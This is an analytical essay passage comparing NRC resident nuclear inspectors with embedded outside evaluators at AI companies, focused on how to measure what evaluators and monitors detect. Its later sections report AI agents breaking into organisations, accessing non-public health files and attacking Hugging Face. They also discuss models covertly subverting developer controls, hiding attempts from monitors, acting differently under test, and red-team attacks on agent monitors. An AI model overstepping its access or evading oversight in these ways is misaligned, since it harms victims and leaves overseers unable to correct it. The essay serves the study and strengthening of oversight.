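The ceiling makes scores from different plants hard to compare. Halving failures raises a plant's score by 5 points if it starts at 90%, but by only half a point if it starts at 99%. An estimate in percentage points may therefore reflect changes at weaker plants more than changes at stronger ones, and it would be better to estimate the proportional change in failures.

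The result is stated per doubling of experience, which suggests a logarithmic relation in which going from one year to two matters as much as going from four to eight. An inspector with eight years of experience would then add 0.9 points more to the score than one with one year. This shape is reasonable if people learn most in their first years on the job.

In an analysis of its 2002 workforce, the NRC distinguished an inspector's total time as a resident from time at the current site and from relevant experience before joining the agency, such as operating reactors for the Navy. An inspector who has just moved after six years at another plant has long experience as a resident but almost none at the new site. If familiarity with a particular plant matters most, moving veterans to distant plants will not help much at first.

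The type of experience matters too. Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* describes a trainee with extensive experience of pressurised water reactors whom the NRC assigned to boiling water reactors, the other main American design. Another trainee, hired straight from college, did well on the boiling water course and was then sent to a pressurised water plant. These are only two anecdotes, but they suggest that inspectors with the same number of years of experience may be very unequally prepared for their plants.

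### From 0.3 points to $1.2 billion

One way to get from the score to the money is to assume that better-trained staff lose fewer days of electricity production:

$$\text{revenue saved} = \Delta s \times d \times N \times r$$

Here $\Delta s$ is the increase in the score, 0.3 points, $N$ is the number of reactors, currently 94, and $r$ is the revenue from one reactor in one day. $d$ is the number of days of lost output that each reactor avoids per year for each point the score rises.

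A 1,000-megawatt reactor produces 24,000 megawatt-hours in a day at full power. At an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour, it earns $960,000. To reach $1.2 billion, the industry would have to gain 1,250 reactor-days a year, or about 13 days at each reactor. As this gain comes from 0.3 points, $d$ would have to be about 44 days per point. Other prices give different numbers, but all of them are large:

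| Price per megawatt-hour | Revenue per reactor-day | Days gained per reactor | Days gained per point of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 | $720,000 | 17.7 | 59 |
| $40 | $960,000 | 13.3 | 44 |
| $60 | $1,440,000 | 8.9 | 30 |

These gains are hard to believe. A reactor running at 90% of capacity loses the equivalent of 36.5 days a year to all causes, including refuelling. For the gains to be real at $40, getting one more task right in every 333 would have to eliminate more than a third of those lost days. The 27 plants that improved significantly in the study by David and colleagues each gained less than five days a year from fewer unplanned outages, even with all the reforms that followed Three Mile Island.

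The sum could instead represent a few very long shutdowns. A reactor shut for a year loses about $350 million at the same price, so doubling inspectors' experience would have to prevent more than three such shutdowns every year. That is also implausible, because nearly every reactor is in the NRC's best performance category.

Most of the $1.2 billion depends on the assumption that raising the drill score would itself prevent lost output. There is little reason to expect this, because the drills test what staff do once an emergency has begun. Classifying an accident correctly and warning the authorities promptly could save lives in a disaster without making the plant run any more days in a normal year. Drill scores and output may well rise together, since a well-managed plant is likely to be good at both, but an inspector who improved only the drills would not raise output.

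Lost revenue also overstates the loss to society. When a reactor stops, other power stations usually replace its electricity, so the public bears the extra cost of running them, as well as any strain on supply. The plant's owner loses the full price of the electricity, but some of that money goes to its competitors.

### Moving experience from one plant to another

Even if the $1.2 billion estimate were right, the NRC couldn't gain that amount by reassigning inspectors. The estimate is the value of doubling inspectors' experience across the industry, and sending a veteran to a distant plant takes that veteran away from another post.

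Suppose the residents at a nearby plant have eight years of experience each and those at a distant plant have two. If experience has the same effect at both plants, swapping the residents would raise the distant plant's score by 0.6 points, for two doublings of experience, and lower the nearby plant's by 0.6, leaving the average unchanged. Amore and colleagues' 2024 recommendation to send experienced inspectors to distant plants would therefore help overall only if experience mattered more there. That could be true, for instance, if regional managers visit distant plants less often and the residents have less support.

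Mixing the teams, with one veteran and one newcomer at each plant, would do a little better. Both teams would then average five years of experience. If scores depend on that average, the distant plant would gain 0.4 points and the nearby plant would lose 0.2, raising the mean across the two plants by 0.1.

To gain much more, the NRC would have to keep inspectors in the job longer. The NRC (1997) reported that residents had become less experienced on average, that the rate at which they left the programme had risen in each of the previous four years, and that it could not train replacements fast enough. It now offers residents a special salary scale and a retention incentive. Their experience may matter more in future, because the NRC expects their baseline inspections to make up for some of the reduction in regional team visits.

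### Does experience raise the scores?

In the 2025 abstract, Amore and colleagues write that doubling experience "increases" scores. Another version of the abstract says only that experience "is associated with" a difference in scores, and this is the safer wording. (That version has the scores going down, presumably by mistake, since it still counts the result as an avoided loss.)

The main reason for caution is the study's finding that inexperienced inspectors tend to go to distant plants. Suppose a nearby plant with an eight-year inspector scores 96.6%, and a distant one with a two-year inspector scores 96.0%. Going from two years to eight doubles experience twice, so the 0.6-point gap exactly matches the estimate of 0.3 points per doubling. But the distant plant might score 96.0% whoever inspected it, because it has trouble hiring and keeping good staff.

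The same remoteness could easily put off both inspectors and plant staff. The NRC tells recruits they can choose from a variety of locations, and it offers a relocation incentive. If experienced inspectors get more say in where they go, they will tend to work where experienced engineers also want to live.

A better comparison follows each plant over time:

$$s_{pt} = a_p + y_t + b\,\log_2(e_{pt}) + u_{pt}$$

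Here $s_{pt}$ is the score of plant $p$ in year $t$, and $e_{pt}$ is its inspectors' experience. The term $a_p$ absorbs everything about the plant that stays the same, and $y_t$ absorbs changes that affect every plant in a given year. The coefficient $b$ is the effect of doubling experience, and $u_{pt}$ is everything else that affects the score. The equation can estimate the effect of experience but not the effect of a plant's distance from its regional office, because that distance doesn't change and is therefore part of $a_p$.

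An inspector who stays at one plant gains a year of experience every year, so a plant that is steadily improving for other reasons will still seem to improve because of its inspector's growing experience. The NRC may also send a veteran to a plant because its scores have fallen, which brings back reverse causation.

### A stricter inspector, a lower score

An experienced inspector can also change the score without changing how well staff would handle a real emergency. This is a bigger concern for training scores than for scrams, because the plant scores itself and the inspector checks only part of the scoring.

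Suppose staff get 94 tasks out of 100 right, but the plant grades leniently and passes three more. A new inspector doesn't notice, and the plant reports 97%. A veteran inspector then arrives, training improves, and staff get 95 right. The veteran also questions the doubtful passes, so the plant lets only one through and reports 96%. The reported score has fallen by a point even though skill has risen by a point. If most veterans improve training and make grading stricter in this way, the true effect of experience is larger than 0.3 points.

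It could also be smaller. An inspector who has worked alongside the same managers for years may become more willing to accept their judgement. In 1997 the Commission asked its staff to weigh this risk to objectivity against the benefits of continuity when deciding how long inspectors should stay at a plant. An experienced inspector might also know which mistakes regional specialists look for, and might help the plant prepare for the exercise through ordinary conversation. The plant's score would then rise even if its staff were no better prepared for an accident that differed from the exercise.

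Researchers could separate strict marking from skill by having the drills marked again. Staff record their classifications, notifications and recommendations on forms and checklists, so assessors who did not know which inspector was at each plant could mark a sample from many plants to the same standard. If inspectors' experience still predicted the new marks, differences in how plants marked themselves would no longer be a good explanation. The forms would not show whether someone had prompted the staff, so assessors would also need recordings of some drills.

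### What happens when an inspector has to leave

To protect inspectors' independence, the NRC limits how long a resident can stay at one plant. For much of the period since the late 1990s, the limit has been seven years. An inspector who reaches it has to leave whether the plant is doing well or badly, so the departure date is much closer to random than the original assignment.

A researcher could compare a plant's scores in the two years before an inspector's scheduled departure with those in the two years after, and subtract the change at plants that kept the same inspectors. The comparison should exclude unscheduled departures, since an inspector might resign because the plant was difficult to work with. If scores were already falling faster than at the other plants before the departure, something besides the change of inspector was affecting them.

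The published indicator covers eight quarters, so it would reflect a sudden change in performance gradually. If replacing an inspector immediately lowered performance by 0.8 points, the indicator would fall by about 0.1 points each quarter and reach the full drop after two years. The researcher would instead need the number of tasks attempted and passed in each quarter.

Even if the departure date is fixed, the NRC could still send a strong inspector to a plant it was worried about. To avoid this problem, the researcher could use the scheduled departure as an instrumental variable, as Bizet and colleagues used tax surprises in France. The estimate would be the average change in scores after scheduled departures divided by the average change in experience, measured in doublings. Both averages would include every scheduled departure, whoever the replacement was.

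This design also has a weakness, because a handover changes more than the inspector's experience. A new inspector may notice problems the previous one overlooked, and the plant may take more care until it knows what the newcomer is like. Comparing handovers with each other would help, since all replacements are new to the site but some are veterans from other plants and others have just finished training. If scores held up better under the veterans, general experience would be a more likely explanation than familiarity with the plant, though the researcher would again have to account for how the NRC chose which plants got veterans.

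The study would also need many handovers. Suppose a plant's two residents have eight and four years of experience, and someone with two years replaces the more experienced one. The team's average falls from six years to three, so we would expect scores to fall by 0.3 points. If staff attempt 100 tasks a year and get 96% right, the comparison has 200 tasks on each side of a handover. A score from 200 tasks has a standard error of about 1.4 points, nearly five times the expected effect. A researcher would need about 335 handovers for an 80% chance of detecting it. If 148 residents all stayed for seven years, there would be about 21 handovers a year, so reaching 335 would take 16 years. Inspectors often leave early, so there would be fewer scheduled departures to study.

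Much of the necessary data should already exist. The NRC instructs its regional offices to collect data on residents so that it can monitor the health of the programme, and it has compared residents' average experience over time and between regions. These averages are too coarse for this purpose. A researcher would need to know which residents were at each plant in each quarter, how much experience they had, and why they left.

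The NRC could easily improve the evidence by assigning some inspectors at random. It could do this when two similar posts open at about the same time and two qualified inspectors would accept either. Each plant would still get an inspector the NRC would have been willing to send there. Over the years, researchers could compare plants whose condition had not influenced which inspector they got.

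## What this means for judging embedded evaluators at AI companies

In September 2026, two leading AI developers promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, much as resident inspectors work inside nuclear plants. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access to a company's staff, systems and records. The number of problems these evaluators find will be as hard to interpret as the number of violations NRC inspectors find. But because the programmes are new, the people setting them up can still decide what to record, a choice that researchers studying old NRC files didn't have.

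### What the companies promised and did

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, made the first promise on 12 September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that every leading AI company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both finished models and how the company trains them. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its competitors.

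Amodei had a good reason for wanting outsiders. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman said his company would also adopt evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

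Anthropic announced the terms for its embedded evaluators in mid-October. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing what was redacted. Other evaluators have less favourable terms. For example, SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons risks, needs approval to publish.

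On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations:

- Apollo Research will assess whether models could work covertly against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a type of training that rewards a model for doing well at tasks.
- Transluce will examine the quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour.
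- Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

This is much less than Altman promised. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that the engagements are short (six people for four months at Apollo, six weeks for Transluce), and that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the first job on Amodei's list. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have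 no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

Governments have mostly encouraged embedded evaluators without requiring them. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called in November for legislation that would include them. California passed two laws in September, one setting standards for organisations that verify AI systems and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

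The most detailed outside account of Anthropic so far came from a separate project that began before the embedded programme. METR studied the company's internal data for 11 weeks, interviewed staff, and reported on 5 November that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful. "We redacted a lot," Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Both reasons are plausible, but the redactions prevent other researchers from checking METR's estimate.

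METR concluded in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. This is reassuring evidence that METR is willing to criticise a company that gives it access, but it doesn't show how many problems METR would find with better access.

### Evaluators and resident inspectors

"Employee-like access" has a close nuclear equivalent. NRC regulations entitle resident inspectors to access "equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", subject to security and radiation rules. The regulations also forbid plant staff from warning each other that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

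| | NRC resident inspectors | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The NRC | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Team | At least two per site | Six | Six at Apollo |
| Length of stay | Years | Ongoing | Weeks or months at first |
| Access | Like a plant employee's | Like an internal risk team's, with exclusions | Set separately for each assessment |
| Control over publication | The NRC | METR, subject to redactions | Varies by assessor |
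| Powers | The NRC can fine a plant or shut it down | To report | To report |

The largest difference is in the last row. An AI company that ignores an evaluator faces only bad publicity, if the evaluator can publish. The French commissions that Bizet and colleagues studied also had no power to punish. They may still have increased reporting, but EDF also answered to a regulator.

Federal rules also protect nuclear workers who take safety concerns to the NRC. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders. If that is true, evaluators will learn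 less from staff even with the same formal access.

The NRC's money also comes largely from the companies it inspects, through fees that federal law requires, but a plant can't choose a cheaper or friendlier inspector. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations and is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access and computing credits, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still has another, because it needs the companies' continued cooperation to do its work and a company can invite a different evaluator next time.

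Amodei took his precedent from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees, not from nuclear power. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs disputes that comparison in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," and that large banks get teams of examiners backed by decades of established process.

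Six people is a fairly large team by nuclear standards. If each works 1,800 hours a year, they supply 10,800 hours, more than five times the baseline inspection hours a two-reactor site received before the 2026 cuts. Krell's point about process is stronger. NRC inspectors have written procedures, a list of legal requirements and specialists they can call on at a regional office. METR's staff have to decide what to look for while keeping up with everything the company produces.

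Working for a government does not guarantee independence either. Allison MacFarlane, a former head of the NRC, told Nilsen that the Fukushima disaster followed years of collusion between the Japanese government and the plant's operator. She fears that political influence could weaken the NRC too.

### Incidents that came to light months later

The public record of AI incidents in 2026 already depends heavily on who noticed what and when. The clearest cases involve AI agents, models that can carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

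| What happened | When | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models broke into three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| A Gemini model, made by Google, broke into outside systems | May | Confirmation came in September |
| An OpenAI agent opened non-public files of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | June | OpenAI learned of it in August and told the government in September |
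| OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its agents on 20 July |

The Anthropic dates come from Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and the Hugging Face dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and press coverage of it.

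Someone who counted these incidents at the end of June would have found none, although three of the four had already happened or begun. A fair comparison between periods therefore counts incidents by when they happened and allows the same time for discovery in each. If half of all incidents take more than three months to discover, the latest three months will appear to have had at most half as many incidents as they did.

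After the attack on Hugging Face became public, companies looked harder for incidents and admitted to more of them, in what ITPro describes as "a wave of admissions". American Banker reports that Anthropic responded to its own breaches by monitoring its tests more closely and working with outside reviewers such as METR. Incident counts for late 2026 could rise just because companies are looking harder and disclosing more. California's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". That total will also be hard to compare with any other company's, because it depends on how closely people looked and what they counted.

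A rise after embedded evaluators arrive would be equally ambiguous. An incident reaches the public only if it happens, somebody inside the company notices it, and the company or its evaluator reports it. Suppose a company has 100 incidents a year, notices 30% of them and reports half of those, so the public hears of 15. The number could double to 30 in three ways:

| | Incidents | Share noticed | Noticed inside | Share reported | Public reports |
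|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100 | 30% | 30 | 50% | 15 |
| Worse conduct | 200 | 30% | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Better detection | 100 | 60% | 60 | 50% | 30 |
| Fuller reporting | 100 | 30% | 30 | 100% | 30 |

An evaluator who can read the company's internal incident log can recognize fuller reporting, because in that case the log still contains 30 incidents. But the evaluator can't tell worse conduct from better detection from the log alone, because it contains 60 incidents in both cases. The nuclear data had the same identification problem, and reading the same log for longer won't solve it.

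Changes in usage complicate this further. If a company runs three times as many agents as last year and incidents double, there are fewer incidents per agent, but the public faces twice as many in total. Evaluators should therefore publish both the number of incidents and a measure of use, such as hours of agent activity.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, so good behaviour in an evaluator's tests may not carry over to ordinary work.

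### What finding nothing is worth

Apollo will assess four claims about OpenAI's models. One is that the models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's controls during internal use. That claim is of little use without another of the four, that the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable.

Suppose a model made five attempts in a year, and the monitoring system catches each one independently with probability $g$. The chance that it catches none is

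$$P(\text{nothing found})=(1-g)^5$$

At a 50% detection rate, the chance of missing all five attempts is about 3%, so finding nothing would be good evidence that the model made fewer than five. At a 10% detection rate, the chance is 59%, and finding nothing would be very weak evidence. The calculation also overstates the monitors' chance of catching at least one attempt, because a model that has learned to hide one can probably hide the next in the same way.

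Evaluators therefore need some way to measure $g$. Feinstein had to infer detection rates from differences between inspectors, but an evaluator inside an AI company can test those rates directly.

### Planting problems to see who finds them

The most direct way to test monitors or evaluators is to plant problems and count how many they find. Suppose a third party hides 20 problems in a company's records and the evaluators find 12. Their detection rate is about 60%, but with only 20 planted problems, the 95% interval runs from about 36% to 81%. If they also found 30 real problems, the best estimate of the true total is 50, and the uncertainty in the detection rate alone gives a range of roughly 37 to 83. Planting 100 problems would narrow that range considerably.

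Companies have already allowed something similar. METR lists two three-week exercises in 2026 in which researchers attacked the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. Both exercises found new vulnerabilities, which can help the companies repair their monitors. To estimate a detection rate, testers must also record how many attempts they made and how many the monitors caught, and they should choose attempts that resemble what a misbehaving model would do rather than the most ingenious attacks they can think of.

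Planted problems are only informative if they are about as hard to find as real ones. People tend to plant problems they already know how to recognise, and evaluators may look harder if they know they are being tested. Either would make the measured rate too high. A good test would draw on past incidents that went unnoticed for months, such as the Medicare case. The evaluators would not know when the test was happening, but somebody senior at the company would have to, so that staff did not waste days responding to an invented emergency.

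### Hours, areas and refusals

Evaluators should also record how many hours they spend on each area. Otherwise, if a report lists ten problems in an area examined for 500 hours and none in one examined for five, readers may think the second area is safer when evaluators may just have missed its problems. The record should separate hours spent reading documents, testing models, watching training and talking to staff, because a single total can mislead, as it did for the Diablo Canyon walkdown.

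It should also include requests that the company refused or delayed. If evaluators ask for 50 sets of records and the company chooses five to withhold, those five could easily contain more problems than the other 45 combined. Apollo's terms help here. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it establishes the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

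What an evaluator examines matters as much as how many hours it spends. METR is studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which is sensible if that run is the most dangerous, but its findings will not show what OpenAI's other training runs are like. An evaluator could examine the largest run plus a few others chosen at random. If it found problems in three of ten randomly chosen runs, then about 30% of all runs would probably have problems that this evaluator can find. Ten runs would give only a rough estimate, but it would not depend on the company or the evaluator guessing correctly where to look.

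### Changing the people

Rotating evaluators can show how much the findings depend on who makes them, as scheduled departures of resident inspectors could at nuclear plants. If one team finds 8 problems a month and its replacement finds 14 in the same area, the second team may be more observant, the company may have become worse, or the second team may be clearing a backlog that the first missed.

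Having two teams swap areas makes it easier to distinguish differences between the teams from changes in the company's conduct. Suppose team A finds eight problems in training and team B finds six in deployment. After they swap, team B finds 12 in training and team A finds four in deployment, so team B has found 1.5 times as many as team A in both areas. If the swap happened on a scheduled date and a second swap restored the original numbers, a change in the company's conduct would be an unlikely explanation.

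Companies may reasonably object that every new evaluator is another person who knows their secrets. Evaluators who stay a long time also learn how the company works. One compromise is to replace a third of the team each year on fixed dates, with an evaluation group choosing the replacements by lot from staff who already have clearance.

### Outcomes that the evaluator does not score

Automatic shutdowns were useful to nuclear researchers because plants could hardly hide them. AI companies have no exact equivalent, but outsiders sometimes notice harm without the company's help. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. Reports from break-in victims and from the cloud companies whose computers the agents use could provide a count of such incidents that neither the developer nor its evaluators control.

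If an embedded programme makes a company more careful, outsiders should eventually notice fewer incidents relative to how much its models are used, even if internal reports rise. But victims miss some incidents, and those who discover a break-in may not know that an AI agent was responsible or which company's model it used. Better forensic tools could also increase the number of incidents outsiders notice. Serious incidents are much rarer than minor ones, so a fall from four a year to two could easily be luck.

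### Two reviewers and the problems neither finds

Two teams that review the same material separately can compare their lists to estimate how many problems both missed, as a plant and its NRC inspectors could after an emergency exercise. If the first team finds 12 problems and the second finds 10, with 6 on both lists, the first team seems to notice about 60% of all problems, which implies a total of 20:

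$$\text{total}\approx\frac{12\times 10}{6}=20$$

Together, the teams found 16 different problems (12 + 10 − 6), so about four of the estimated 20 remain undiscovered. Because the numbers are so small, the estimate of 20 has a standard error of about three, and the teams could plausibly have missed anywhere from none to about ten.

As with the exercises, the estimate will be too low if some problems are easier for everyone to find. Suppose there are 30 problems, 10 obvious and 20 obscure, and each team finds 90% of the obvious ones and 20% of the obscure ones. Each team finds 13, with about nine in common, so together they find about 17. The formula estimates a total of 19, so the teams would think they had missed two problems when they had missed about 13.

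In the extreme case, both teams have the same blind spot. If neither can read Slack, neither will list problems that appear only there, however independent the teams are. Both will also miss the same problems if they search the company's records with the same AI model and it overlooks the same things for both. The result of the calculation is therefore closer to a minimum than to the true total, and it will be more accurate if the teams have different access and methods.

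OpenAI's four assessors can't currently provide this check, because each is studying a different subject. Two assessors who find different problems in different areas may each have missed half the problems there. One employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, carried out the October test of OpenAI's monitoring. If two such testers worked separately for the first week and compared their lists of problems before working together, they could estimate how much they were missing with almost no extra work.

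### What happens when the company picks the auditor

California assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who worked on both of the state's new auditor laws, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators' contracts with the companies they judge can create a conflict of interest. The best evidence on how much such conflicts matter comes from factories in India.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India. The law required the plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the researchers instead assigned auditors by lot and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements to check them. In the second year, these auditors also earned more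 if their readings were accurate.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an excessive reading as within the limit. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

Plants under the new system were cleaner, but their auditors reported higher pollution readings. Someone who saw only the auditors' reports would have concluded that these plants were dirtier. The researchers could avoid this mistake only because somebody had measured the pollution again. The same problem makes NRC findings hard to interpret.

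The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the lottery, the central fund, the repeat measurements or the bonus helped most. If the repeat measurements were essential, paying AI evaluators from a central fund would not be enough. Checking an AI evaluator's work is also harder than repeating a chimney measurement, because two honest evaluators may disagree about whether a model's behaviour is a problem at all.

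METR refuses payment, but this addresses only part of what the Indian experiment changed, because companies still choose their evaluators. Governments could go further by charging every large developer a fee and assigning evaluators at random from an approved list. California's registry might eventually provide that list. With so few qualified organisations, random assignment would sometimes produce a poor match, and security clearance would take time, but companies could no longer choose evaluators because they had been lenient.

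*Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2013) reports an experiment in which Norway's environmental regulator randomly assigned firms to different kinds of monitoring. On-site audits found more violations than firms reported when they audited themselves. Because the regulator assigned audits at random rather than sending auditors to the worst firms, the likely explanation is that firms left out violations or failed to notice them. Firms that received an on-site audit also complied better afterwards.

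An AI company and its evaluator could copy this design. The company would divide its safety work into, say, 40 areas and review them all. After it submitted its results, the evaluator would examine ten areas chosen at random. If the company had reported two problems per area and the evaluator found five, the company would be reporting about 40% of what an outsider can find. Comparing later problems in the ten audited areas with those in the other 30 would show whether the audits had also improved conduct. But if lessons from the audits had spread to the other areas, the comparison would understate the audits' benefit.

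### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The NRC oversees 94 reactors, but only a handful of companies develop the most advanced AI models, which is too few for most of the methods that researchers have used on nuclear plants. Suppose six companies agreed to take evaluators, and a lottery chose three of them to go first. Even if evaluators had no effect, there would be a one in 20 chance that those three would all improve more than the other three. A smaller or less consistent difference would be even weaker evidence. In practice, companies volunteer, and the first to do so may already be the most careful or have the most to repair after an incident. Comparing teams, training runs or months within one company is therefore more promising than comparing companies.

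AI systems also change much faster than reactors. American reactors are about 42 years old on average, so an inspector can use what they learn about a plant for years. Anthropic finished training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. An evaluator who measured a 60% detection rate on the first of these could not assume the same rate for the third, which might be better at hiding its mistakes or make new kinds of mistakes. Evaluators would have to repeat planted tests for each major model, and any change in incident rates after they arrived could also be due to differences between the models.

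The rulebook is the hardest part of NRC inspections to copy. The NRC holds every plant to government requirements, whereas AI evaluators mostly check whether a company has kept its own promises. A company that keeps 36 of its 40 promises has four breaches, while one that keeps all five of its vague promises has none. Counting breaches would favour the second company and give the first a reason to promise less next year.

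Common standards would help, but the gap between the NRC's regional offices suggests that standards alone would not make counts comparable. Until AI evaluators share a rulebook, they could at least write down what counts as a problem before they start looking. They could also ask a second team to classify a sample of cases without seeing the first team's decisions. If the teams disagreed about a third of the cases, a change of evaluator could account for all of a 20% rise in recorded problems from one year to the next.
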